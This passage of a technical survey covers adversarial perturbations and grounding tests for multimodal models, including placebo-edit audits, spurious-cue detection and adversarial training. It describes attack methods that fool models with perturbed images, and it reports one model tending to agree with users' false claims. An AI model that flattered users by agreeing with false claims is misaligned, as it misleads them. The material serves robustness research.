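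If the same is true of the green banana, a perturbation that makes a model answer "yellow" may contain faint patterns that accompanied the word "yellow" in training. The model would then be basing its answer on the image, but on a part of it that doesn't justify the answer to a person. It still wouldn't be clear whether the model had used such patterns when it originally answered "green".

Several replies narrowed the claim. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, noted that when the wrong class is random, the perturbations can also carry faint traces of ordinary robust features. A linear classifier that used only ten robust features scored 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 pictures after training on the random-class set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that seems to be the ImageNet figure. The leak looks more serious against the CIFAR-10 figure of 63.3%. The same classifier scored 6.8%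 on the fixed-class set, which is worse than guessing, so leakage doesn't explain the original result on that set.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that carry no such patterns. Each step pushed one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten similar networks on the right one. The perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time. They made a newly trained network give the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network scored 2.5% on normal pictures, compared with 23.7% with ordinary PGD.

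Nakkiran also trained a network to tell black images from white ones, on data with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule for this task can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, but changes of 0.01 fooled the trained network on almost every test image. The weakness came from fitting the wrong labels. The data contained no hidden patterns for an attack to exploit.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. That seems to be the right conclusion from the two sets of experiments, so we can't tell from an attack's success which kind of weakness it used.

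Later findings are mixed. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, so they may be less alien than they look. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features are much less useful when a network learns without labels. One such method, contrastive learning, trains a network to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning from images with only non-robust features gave 43% of the accuracy it gave with ordinary images, compared with 79% for images with only robust features. The paper describes non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. Vision encoders such as CLIP learn by matching images to captions, so results from ordinary classifiers may not fully carry over to them.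 In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that overlapping concepts inside the network may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their small models, changing the amount of overlap changed robustness, and training for robustness changed the overlap. If they are right, a perturbation could produce the answer "yellow" without resembling anything found in pictures of yellow bananas.

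### When random noise brings the answer back

Adding random noise to an attacked image often improves the model's answer. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports this for LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder. The strongest attack reduced the model's scores to nearly zero, and noise raised them to about the level of models whose encoders were trained to resist attacks. The noise barely affected performance on clean images. It still helped when the attack averaged its gradients over many noisy copies of the image, but not when attackers could adapt fully to the defence.

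The noise also moved the attacked image's visual features back towards those of the clean image. The cosine similarity between the two sets of features, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, rose from 0.53 to 0.71. According to the paper, the attack pushes an image into an unusual, unstable region of the encoder's feature space, and random changes tend to move it out again. Clean images lie in a broad, stable region, so the same noise affects them less.

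Random noise can't add information about the picture. If adding noise makes a model say "green" again, either the attacked image still contained evidence for "green" or the model is guessing. The blank-image baseline separates these explanations. In the invented example, suppose noise raises the attacked accuracy from 10% to 65%. A recovery to 45%, the blank-image accuracy, could come from the language prior, since the noise might destroy both the perturbation and the evidence. But on at least 20 of every 100 questions, the model is now right where it was wrong with a blank image. Apart from lucky guesses, those answers must come from evidence that the attack left in place.

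The published recovery on question answering is less conclusive. One of the paper's robust comparison models averaged 26% on four sets of questions under the strongest attack, against 55% for the ordinary model on clean images, and a model might score 26% from the text alone. The captions are better evidence. The robust model scored about 42 on a standard measure of caption quality, while the ordinary model scored 1 under attack and 100 on clean images. Scoring near 42 would be very hard without seeing the picture.

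In many cases the attack seems to have overridden the evidence without removing it. Such an error is a failure of robustness and doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the evidence before the attack. If adding noise doesn't restore the original answer, the tester learns much less, because the attack may have been strong enough to survive the noise.

A recovery doesn't prove that the attack used an accidental flaw instead of a real pattern, though *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for that reading. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to attacked CIFAR-10 images. Images from ordinary PGD kept the wrong label 95% of the time, while 86% of those from Nakkiran's method went back to the correct one. But the network had seen the same kinds of transformation in training, which encourages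 it to rely on features that survive them. Crawford and colleagues also warn that the test depends on those transformations and their strength. LLaVA's recovery under noise didn't happen under the same conditions, so it doesn't show which kind of weakness the attack exploited.

A more direct test is to train several copies of the network from different random starting points. If the perturbation changes the copies' outputs as much as a real change of class would, it has probably altered a pattern they all use. When perturbations were limited to a small size, many affected only the attacked network, while a larger limit produced perturbations that mostly altered shared patterns. Few testers could afford to train several copies of a large multimodal model.

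For a recovery test, the tester should fix the noise strength and the number of noisy copies in advance, and also test the clean image with the same noise added. Trying noise until the model answers correctly on one copy would make almost any attack look reversible.

### Placebo edits

Removing the evidence is still the most direct test of grounding, but it needs a control for the damage that any edit does. The control is a placebo edit, which applies the same kind and amount of editing away from the evidence. The tester also has to keep the answer fixed, because if the model generates a new answer after each edit, a change from "green" to "yellow" might mean that it lost the evidence or only that a close second choice became the top one.

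Let $\ell(x)$ be the log-probability of "green" with the original picture, $x_E$ the picture with the peel covered and $x_O$ the picture with an equal area covered elsewhere. Covering the peel causes the evidence drop, $d_E=\ell(x)-\ell(x_E)$. Covering the other area causes the placebo drop, $d_O=\ell(x)-\ell(x_O)$. Evidence dependence is the first drop minus the second:

$$\psi=d_E-d_O.$$

Three invented models show why it needs both drops:

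| Model | Original picture | Peel covered | Tabletop covered | $d_E$ | $d_O$ | $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the peel | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.12 | 1.39 |
| Is confused by any edit | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Ignores the picture | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two models have the same evidence drop, so a tester who covered only the peel would think they were equally well grounded. The last two have the same $\psi$ for opposite reasons, so the tester needs to report the placebo drop too.

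The original picture cancels out of the difference, leaving $\psi=\ell(x_O)-\ell(x_E)$. For the first model, this is the natural logarithm of 0.80/0.20, measured in nats. A difference of one nat means the answer is about 2.72 times as likely in one condition as in the other.

A placebo for the peel must be matched in the same way as a random mask, and it must also avoid the banana and its reflection. Covering a cup about the size of the peel is a stricter comparison than covering bare wall, because covering an object may disturb a model more than covering an empty surface.

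The tester can also change the question. If it asks about the cup instead, covering the cup should lower the correct answer's score more than covering the banana does. If covering the banana lowers the score more whatever the question, the model may just be sensitive to edits in the centre of the picture.

### The fixed-answer audit

*Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to video models that predict when an event happens. One query is "another person is fixing a doorknob", and the correct answer is 13.2 to 23.7 seconds. The benchmark, Charades-STA, counts a prediction as correct if its overlap with the annotated interval is at least half of the total time the two cover.

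The audit runs as follows:

1. Compute the log-probability of the annotated interval, averaged over the tokens of the answer, with the original video.
2. Black out the sampled frames inside the interval and score the same answer again.
3. Black out as many frames chosen at random outside the interval, score the answer, and average over three such draws.
4. Subtract the placebo drop from the evidence drop to get $\psi$.
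5. To measure the effect of training, take the questions that both the trained model and its base model answer correctly, and average the change in $\psi$. Jin and colleagues call this average $\Gamma$.

Comparing the models only on questions that both get right keeps a gain in accuracy from being mistaken for a gain in evidence dependence. To see how large $\Gamma$ could be by chance, the researchers compared pairs of models trained in the same way from different random seeds. The 95% intervals reached up to 0.23 nats per token from zero, so the researchers treat only larger changes as real and call this limit the audit's resolution.

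They then audited six models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was correct on 48.0% of the questions. The last column of the table below shows how often each model still gave an interval when every frame was black. The base model did so for 12% of the videos.

| Training | Accuracy gain (points) | $\Gamma$ (nats per token) | Black videos given an interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on annotated intervals | 9.4 | −0.09 | 78% |
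| Preference for clean over corrupted video | 8.8 | −0.03 | 3% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for overlap | 13.6 | 0.00 | 32% |
| Time-R1 (public model) | 12.2 | +0.02 | 80% |
| TimeZero (public model) | 19.8 | −0.08 | 97% |
| VideoChat-R1 (public model) | 20.1 | +0.05 | 100% |

Accuracy rose by 9 to 20 points, but the models' dependence on the event's frames never changed by more than the measurement's resolution.

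Fine-tuning on 2,400 annotated examples raised the share of black videos for which the model gave an interval from 12% to 78%. The fine-tuned model was correct on 14% of the black videos, compared with under 1% for the base model. VideoChat-R1 gave an interval for 100% of them, but that figure is less useful because no model declined a black video when it used VideoChat-R1's prompt format. Declining black videos does not show that a model's answers depend on the evidence in the video. The model trained to prefer clean video hardly ever answered a black one, and its $\Gamma$ was still close to zero.

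A $\Gamma$ of zero means that a model depends on the event as much as the base model did, not that it ignores the event. The base model's $\psi$ was about 0.2 nats per token. An answer has about 18 tokens, so hiding the event made the whole answer roughly 37 times less likely than hiding other frames did. When Jin and colleagues let the base model generate new answers, hiding the event removed 69% of the accuracy that remained after the placebo edit.

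The new correct answers also depended on the video. Of the answers that the model trained with a reward for overlap got right and its base model got wrong, 24% stayed correct when the event was hidden and 88% when other frames were hidden. The public models also got better at finding events. When the researchers moved an event to another part of the video, these models' predictions followed it 15 to 21 percentage points more often than the base model's did. These results are compatible with an unchanged $\Gamma$, because the event's frames can be enough to locate it without being necessary. For example, if the frames just before a repair show someone walking up to the door with a screwdriver, they may be enough to locate the repair even when it is hidden.

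The resolution, 0.23 nats per token, is about as large as the base model's entire evidence dependence, so training could have doubled or eliminated that dependence without counting as an effect. The individual estimates are more precise than this suggests, since none of the six models' 95% intervals reached further than 0.16 from zero. These intervals make a large increase very unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a decrease. Fine-tuning probably did weaken the model's dependence on the event, because it lowered $\psi$ by 0.09, about half of the base model's value, and the share of accuracy lost when the event was hidden also fell, by 15 points.

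Random placebo frames are also scattered, so hiding them is a milder edit than hiding the continuous stretch of frames that shows the event. Jin and colleagues repeated the audit with continuous placebos, and $\Gamma$ for the accuracy-trained models stayed between −0.07 and +0.03.

The audit can detect much stronger dependence when it exists. On questions about slide decks, hiding the pages with the evidence raised the same base model's loss by 2.00 nats per token, while hiding as many other pages did not raise it. The small values on Charades-STA therefore reflect the task and the models, not just an insensitive measure. They may be small partly because much of a written interval is predictable formatting.

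Some of the accuracy gain had little to do with seeing events better. A second team had independently annotated the same videos for 870 of the questions. The three public models led the base model by 9 to 19 points on the original annotations but were about level with it on the new ones. Setting every interval predicted by another model, TimeLens-8B, to 8 seconds raised its accuracy on the original annotations from 41.7% to 67.8%, so a model can gain many points just by learning how long one team's intervals usually are.

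The choice of annotation also affects the audit, which defines the evidence as the frames inside the annotated interval. If the annotators started the interval too late, some of the true evidence would fall in the placebo region and make $\psi$ too small. The audit scores the fixed answer immediately after the question, whereas TimeZero and Time-R1 normally write out some reasoning first, so the measured dependence on the frames may differ from that in ordinary use.

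## Identifying the spurious cue

Suppose a model sees a green banana on a market stall and gives "green" a probability of 0.90. The probability is still 0.80 with the peel covered, but only 0.05 with a blank image, so the model must be using something else in the picture. The tester can look for the cue in four steps:

1. Perturb each region of the picture, or each frame of the video, and map where this does the most damage to the answer.
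2. Compare the map with the annotated evidence.
3. Where they disagree, guess what the model is using, such as the background, an object that often appears nearby, printed text, or the position of an event in the video.
4. Edit only that cue and measure again.

The first three steps only produce a hypothesis. The last one tests it.

### Confining the attack to a region

An evidence mask can supply the map, but the result depends on the fill. To avoid having to choose one, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, measured the smallest adversarial perturbation that changes a classifier's answer while staying inside a set of pixels $S$:

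$$\epsilon_S=\min_\delta \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to a changed answer and } \delta_i=0 \text{ for } i\notin S.$$

If the region $S$ contains what the classifier relies on, a small perturbation inside it should be enough to change the prediction, and a perturbation confined to the rest of the picture should need to be larger. The attack used PGD and reset changes outside the permitted region to zero at every step, which gives an upper limit on $\epsilon_S$.

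A fair map also needs to compare blocks of equal area, because an attack can change more pixels in a larger region. If the banana covers 20 of 196 patches, the rest of the picture has 8.8 times as many pixels. Even if every gradient entry had the same size, an attack with a per-pixel limit would raise the loss 8.8 times as much outside the banana as inside it. With a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the ratio would be about three.

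Suppose the tester attacks five peel-sized blocks of the market picture, each with a budget of 2/255. The loss rises by 0.3 for the peel, 1.4 for a wooden crate, 0.4 for a price card and 0.2 for each of two stretches of wall. The peel accounts for 12% of the total, less than the 20% expected if all five blocks mattered equally. The crate accounts for 56%, so it is the most likely spurious cue.

Hsieh and colleagues tested their measure on small classifiers, not on multimodal models. On photographs, regions ranked by plain gradients were nearly as easy to attack as those chosen by a method they had designed for the purpose. PGD follows the same gradients, so this result supports gradient maps less than it seems to. Their own method has the advantage of scoring pixels in combination with random sets of other pixels, so it can find two regions that seem irrelevant separately but matter together,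 like the peel and its reflection in the kettle.

### Why damage outside the evidence is only a lead

In a vision transformer, the vector for each patch takes in information from other patches. Leaving out some details, one layer of attention updates the vector $v_i$ of patch $i$ to

$$v_i'=v_i+\sum_j a_{ij}Wv_j,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention that patch $i$ pays to patch $j$ and $W$ is a learned matrix. If an attack changes the crate's vector $v_j$ by $d$, the peel's vector changes by $a_{ij}Wd$, even though no pixel of the peel has changed. With attention spread evenly over 196 patches, about 90% of what a peel patch takes in comes from outside the peel. An attack on the crate can therefore work by corrupting the model's reading of the peel.

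A perturbation can also add false evidence. When Hsieh and colleagues asked why a classifier labeled a handwritten 7 as a 7 and not a 9, their method highlighted an empty area at the upper left, where an extra stroke would make the digit look like a 9.

A tester who has the model's weights can partly separate these cases by attacking the crate and then restoring the encoder's original vectors for the peel. If the answer returns to "green", the attack worked by changing the peel's vectors. If it doesn't, the crate may be a cue, or the attack may have added a signal there. In both cases, the language model mixes information between patches again after the encoder does.

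Some encoders limit how much information mixes between tokens. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) inspected the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a short video. They found that each token could attend to only 64 of 2,048 tokens, and they measured no attention between separate groups of frames. Perturbing one group therefore can't corrupt the encoder's vectors for another. But the language model does attend across groups, so if perturbing frames outside the evidence changes the answer, that still doesn't prove the model relied on a spurious cue.

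### Editing the cue in both directions

The tester now edits the suspected cue and leaves everything else alone. There are two tests. Removing the cue from pictures that contain the evidence should reduce correct answers, and adding it to pictures without the evidence should produce false ones. For the answer "green", suitable edits include:

| Suspected cue | Removing it | Adding it |
|---|---|---|
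| Background | Move the green banana to a plain table | Put a yellow banana on the market stall |
| Nearby object | Replace the crate with a basket | Put the crate beside a yellow banana |
| Printed text | Erase "green" from the price card | Write "green" on a yellow banana's card |
| Position in the video | Move the green banana's scene from the end to the middle | Put a yellow banana's scene at the end |

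Suppose the edits to the crate give these results:

| How often the model answers "green" | With crate | Without crate |
|---|---|---|
| Green bananas | 90% | 68% |
| Yellow bananas | 24% | 3% |

The crate passes both tests. Removing it lowers accuracy by 22 points, and adding it makes the model wrongly call another 21% of yellow bananas green.

Removing the crate could lower accuracy because every edit makes the model less likely to say "green", and adding it could produce false answers because every edit makes "green" more likely. Neither effect alone would explain both results. Making the same edits with another object of similar size, such as a bucket, shows how much of each change is specific to crates.

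The evidence should also be easy to see in these pictures. If the banana is blurred or tiny, guessing its colour from the setting may be the best anyone could do. In clear pictures, the second test sets the cue against the evidence. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, likewise recommend using pictures that contradict learned expectations to identify answers that come from them.

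### Cues in ordinary photographs

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Seeing What's Not There*, automates the search for cues without editing any pictures. For each kind of object, GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear with it. An object detector then ranks real photographs by how clearly each suggested cue is present, producing one ranking per cue. SpurLens measures how often the multimodal model reports the object in the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of a ranking, and identifies the cue with the largest difference between the two ends.

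Llama-3.2, for example, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. It was also seven times as likely to falsely detect a hydrant in a street scene as in a random picture.

The averages over the object categories of COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, were as follows. Each figure is how often the model said the object was there:

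| Model | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

All five models failed in both ways, but the object still mattered much more than the cue. The models recognised most of the objects without the cue, and the cue alone led them to report an object that wasn't there in at most about a fifth of the pictures.

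Reporting the largest of many differences exaggerates the effect. Even if a model recognised 88% of objects whatever else was in the picture, the largest difference among 20 independent comparisons between two sets of 100 photographs could average about nine points by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and found that chance didn't explain them, but the reported differences are probably too large. Measuring the chosen cue's effect again on new photographs would correct this. SpurLens also selects the cue separately for each test, so the table doesn't show that any single cue passes both tests.

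Photographs with and without a road differ in many other ways, so the rankings can't isolate the road's effect. Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating a cue's effect. They took COCO photographs that contained an object and dropped the object's patches before the encoder processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of the pictures with the strongest cue and 15.1% of those without the cue, compared with 5.5% for a black image. The outline of the missing patches may have revealed some objects, which could raise both rates but doesn't easily explain the difference between them.

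Hosseini and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder alone, using a dataset designed to contain strong cues. Without the cue, the classifiers' accuracy fell by about 6 points, about as much as Qwen2-VL's did on the same dataset. Some of the dependence on cues therefore seems to arise before the language model is involved.

### Generating pictures that contain a cue

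A tester can also use optimisation to find the cue. *GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) starts with a picture that lacks some object and alters it until a model reports the object. One example is a picture of a banana on a plate with no knife. After the edit, the banana's stem looks a little like the edge of a blade, and several models report a knife.

GHOST doesn't optimise pixels. It changes the picture's CLIP embedding $c$, a vector that summarises the content, to minimise

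$$-\ln p(\text{Yes}\mid q,\Pi(c))+\lambda_1\cos(c,t)+\lambda_2\lVert c-c_0\rVert_2^2.$$

The question $q$ asks whether the object is in the image, and a small network $\Pi$ translates the embedding $c$ into visual tokens for the model under test. The second term keeps $c$ away from $t$, the embedding of phrases such as "a photo of a knife", and the last term keeps it near the original embedding $c_0$. An image generator then redraws the original image to match the new embedding. An object detector discards any result in which it finds the object.

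GHOST succeeded on 2,816 of 9,423 pictures (29.9%) for Qwen2.5-VL, and on 28.1% and 32.4% for two other models. An earlier method, DASH, succeeded on about 0.1% of a larger set, but the comparison is unfair to DASH because it looks for real photographs that fool a model and was designed to search a collection of billions. Of the pictures that fooled Qwen2.5-VL, 66.5% also fooled GPT-4o, so the weakness isn't specific to one model.

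Some of the pictures may really show something like the object. People judged it absent in 86.3% of their votes on the pictures made for Qwen2.5-VL, but not in the other 13.7%. A picture that divides human viewers is poor evidence of a spurious cue, and it could fool a second model because it may resemble the object. Yazdan Parast and colleagues also tried GHOST on statements such as "the boat is near the shore", with a success rate of 32.2%, but they used no detector for these, so someone has to check that the edit didn't make the statement true.

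GHOST performs only the second test and doesn't identify the feature it added. The tester has to compare the original and altered pictures, describe the difference, then add and remove that feature in other pictures. Redrawing the original picture from its unaltered embedding is a useful control because it shows whether the generator alone causes false reports.

Another way to get readable edits is to add a realism term to an ordinary attack. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, look for the edited picture $x'$ that minimises

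$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+\gamma L(x',\tilde y)-\tau\hat q(x',\tilde y)+\beta\lVert x'-x\rVert_0.$$

Here $L$ is the loss on a chosen wrong class $\tilde y$, $\hat q$ estimates how typical the image is of that class, and the last term counts the changed values. PGD has no term like $\hat q$, so its result can look like noise.

To find out what such edits contain, they repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on WaterBirds, a dataset where water birds usually appear on water and land birds on land. They trained a ResNet-50 on edited pictures with the wrong labels and tested it on normal ones. Its accuracy on its worst-performing group was 76.1%, compared with 56.6% and 61.7% after training on two kinds of PGD perturbation and 65.0% after ordinary training. The realistic edits therefore seem to contain more of the bird and less of the background. However, some of the improvement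 over PGD may come from the term that limits the number of changed values, which PGD also lacks.

A realistic edit can still change the cue. A typical picture of a water bird includes water, so $\hat q$ may reward adding water. For a controlled test, the tester has to confine the edit to the suspected cue and check the result by eye.

### Evidence that never registers and evidence that loses

A model can follow a spurious cue because it never encoded the relevant evidence, or because it encoded the evidence but gave the cue more weight. If a model calls a yellow banana in a crate "green" but answers "yellow" once the crate is removed, it could already detect the peel's colour with the crate present. If it is still wrong, it may not have encoded the colour.

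Sethuraman and colleagues designed the five tests in REVEAL around this difference. In the table, the score for split frames is the share of originally correct answers that survived, and the others are accuracy. The last column gives the researchers' diagnosis:

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | People | Visual signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the camera's movement | 24.3% | 18.0% | 98% | Never encoded |
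| Combine a scene split across frames | 11% | Not tested | 97% | Never encoded |
| Reject a user's false claim | 78.9% | 38.6% | 89.6% | Overridden |
| Follow a recipe shown out of order | 69.1% | 16.0% | 94.9% | Overridden |
| Notice cuts and shuffled frames | 30.6% | 2.8% | 97% | Overridden |

Guessing would give 16.7% on camera movement and 50% on false claims. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is therefore close to chance on camera movement, and its result on false claims shows that it clearly tends to agree with the user.

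To support the diagnoses, Sethuraman and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The classifiers chose among four camera movements and were right 39.3% of the time at the vision encoder and 32% to 37% of the time in later stages. The researchers treat the signal as absent, but "weak" would be more accurate, since 39.3% is well above the 25% expected from guessing. For a signal that the model overrides, the classifiers succeeded at the encoder but fell to chance in the last layers of the language model.

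The split-frame test is harder to interpret. It spreads each frame over four mostly black copies, each showing about a fifth of the picture in narrow strips. Gemini's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%, but some of the lost answers may have been sensible refusals, because the options included "Cannot determine from the video", which counted as wrong. A control supports the diagnosis better. Arranging the same four copies in a single grid recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the models' difficulty lay in combining the strips over time.

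In an earlier version of the work, Sethuraman and colleagues measured how much the video affects the output by comparing Qwen2.5-VL-7B's next-token probabilities for a real video and a blank one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions, was 4.27 for neutral questions but 0.48 for leading ones, such as a question that lists the steps of a recipe and then asks for the last action. With random noise in place of the blank video, the figures were 1.98 and 0.10. The video therefore had little influence on the next token when the question was leading. But if that token is only the "The" at the start of a sentence, the video may still affect the words that give the answer.

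### Using the image without the question

In multiple-choice tests, the spurious cue can be in the answer options. Suppose a video shows a man eating a banana, and the question asks what he picked up after closing the fridge. The options are a banana, a violin, a tent, a ladder and a surfboard. A model can choose the banana because it is the only option that appears in the video, without reading the question or working out when anything happened.

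Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025), in *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, found that models can often choose the correct answer from the image and options alone. On six image and video benchmarks, five models averaged 61.1% with the image, question and options, and 51.6% without the question. Choosing the option that CLIP rated most similar to the image gave 42.1%. On NExT-QA, a video benchmark with five options per question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 79.6% with the question and 62.3% without it, so it kept about 71% of its advantage over random guessing.

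Zhang and colleagues also report that the bias affects more than 80% of questions, but they count a question if any of the five models answers it correctly without reading it. With five options per question, five models guessing independently would meet that criterion on 67% of questions. The stricter count is more convincing, because all five models were right on 27% of the NExT-QA questions and guessing would produce that result on only about 0.03%.

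A model with this failure can pass every image-based check described so far. The banana question would have high image information gain, because the model could only guess from a blank video. Hiding the banana would lower the answer's probability, and an edit of the same size elsewhere would not. The model depends heavily on the right object, but not on the moment that makes it the right answer. To detect this, the tester has to remove the question, or keep the video and options and ask instead what the man picked up before closing the fridge.

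Replacing the wrong options also removes the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called GroundAttack, in which one model describes the picture or video and another uses the description to write 128 wrong answers. The method sorts these into four groups by meaning and keeps the answer from each group that best matches the image. On NExT-QA, this reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy without the question from 62.3% to 25.6%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. With the question, accuracy fell from 79.6% to 50.4%. The researchers ran no human study of the new options, so some of that second drop may come from "wrong" options that are actually correct. Anyone using this method should first have people answer a sample of the questions with the new options.

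## Training on the perturbed inputs

Developers can also use perturbed pictures to train a model, in two opposite ways. One is to show the model a perturbed picture of the green banana and train it to answer "green", which teaches it to keep its answer when the pixels change slightly. The other is to use the perturbed picture to get a wrong answer, such as "yellow", and then train the model to be less likely to give that answer to the original picture. This is meant to teach the model that an answer given without the evidence is wrong.

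Training can do harm if a perturbation hides the evidence for an answer but the target stays the same. If a mask hides a fruit's peel and the target is still "green", the model can lower its loss only by guessing the colour from the question or the rest of the picture.

### Keeping the answer under attack

Training for robustness puts the search for a perturbation inside ordinary training. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the objective is

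$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta, q, y)\Big].$$

For each batch, PGD first holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most. An ordinary training step then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. With three PGD steps, each weight update takes four gradient computations instead of one.

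A model can do well on this objective without any grounding. In the earlier example where 95% of the bananas are yellow, the model that ignores the pictures has an average loss of about 0.2, which no perturbation can raise. Suppose a second model uses the peel's colour and has a loss of 0.02 on clean pictures, but PGD raises this to 1.9. Ordinary training would favour this second model, but min-max training would favour the first. Min-max training may therefore make a model rely more on its language prior, unless the model can learn to recognise the peel's colour even under attack.

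*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* applied the objective to LLaVA with a budget of 4/255 and three PGD steps. The training updated the language model and the connecting network but left the vision encoder fixed. The table gives average scores on two captioning and four question-answering datasets, with clean images and under the paper's strongest attack at 8/255:

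| Vision encoder | Min-max training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | No | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Standard CLIP | Yes | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |
| CLIP made robust, features kept close to the original | No | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Pretrained on perturbed images with captions | No | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
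| Pretrained on perturbed images with captions | Yes | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

With the standard encoder, min-max training made the model worse on clean images and no better under attack. This is probably because the attack could still scramble the fixed encoder's output, and the rest of the model couldn't undo the damage. If the model had simply learned to ignore the picture, it would have kept its 36.5% under attack.

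Most of the robustness in the last row comes from the encoder. Min-max training raised the score on attacked questions by 4.3 points and lowered it on clean ones by 2.5. Captions seem to matter in the encoder's pretraining, since an encoder trained only to classify perturbed photographs reached 10.1% on attacked questions, though it was also smaller. Updating the robust encoder during min-max training lowered the attacked caption score from 43.5 to 35.1.

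The robust model uses its images. It could hardly score 92 on captions otherwise, and its features for attacked and clean images had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, compared with 0.53 for standard CLIP. But it may still use the wrong part of an image. If a wooden crate appears with green bananas in the training images, it also appears with them in the perturbed copies, so min-max training does not penalize the model for relying on the crate.

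### Perturbing the instruction

An adversary can also act on the text. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, added one to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model generates several responses to each question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. The adversary shifts the model's internal vectors for the formatting instruction, within a limit, to lower the reward. It doesn't change the image, the question or the correct answer. A penalty discourages the model from changing its output when the vectors shift.

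Tang and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven benchmarks with reworded instructions. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.9 points after ordinary RLVR, 1.1 points after RLVR with five instruction templates, and 0.1 points after the full method. The full method also used the five templates and a reward that distinguishes wrong answers from badly formatted ones. On exam questions, rewording raised accuracy by 0.6 points with the adversary and left it unchanged without the adversary. They treat differences of up to 1.5 points as inconclusive, so the adversary may have contributed nothing. A model that ignores the image could also pass this test by making the same guess under every wording.

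### Turning attacked answers into rejected examples

Liu, Xiong and colleagues wanted to teach models that ungrounded answers are wrong. Their method, Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization (MBPO), prepares its main training data as follows:

1. Score 60,000 examples by image information gain, using a small model, and keep the 10,000 with the highest scores.
2. Perturb each picture with 20 PGD steps of 4/255 to make the correct response less likely.
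3. Ask the model the same question about the perturbed picture, and use its response as the rejected example.
4. Pair both responses with the original picture, and assign a reward of 2 to the correct response and 0 to the rejected one.

Training then converts each reward $R_i$ into an advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the update. MBPO uses the rule from GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm:

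$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

Rewards of 2 and 0 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training makes the model more likely to answer "green" and less likely to answer "yellow" when given the original picture of the green banana. If the attack fails and the model repeats the correct response word for word, the two updates cancel.

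MBPO also trains on about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions with ordinary pictures. The model generates 16 responses to each, and the correct ones earn a reward. The researchers tested the components separately on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using two general benchmarks (MMStar and MM-Vet) and a test of how often the model's image descriptions mention an absent object:

| Training | Descriptions with an absent object | MMStar | MM-Vet |
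|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| Rejected examples from random noise | 12.4% | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Rejected examples from PGD | 7.5% | 62.1 | 61.3 |
| Ordinary questions only | 9.1% | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| PGD examples and ordinary questions (MBPO) | 6.4% | 63.0 | 64.4 |

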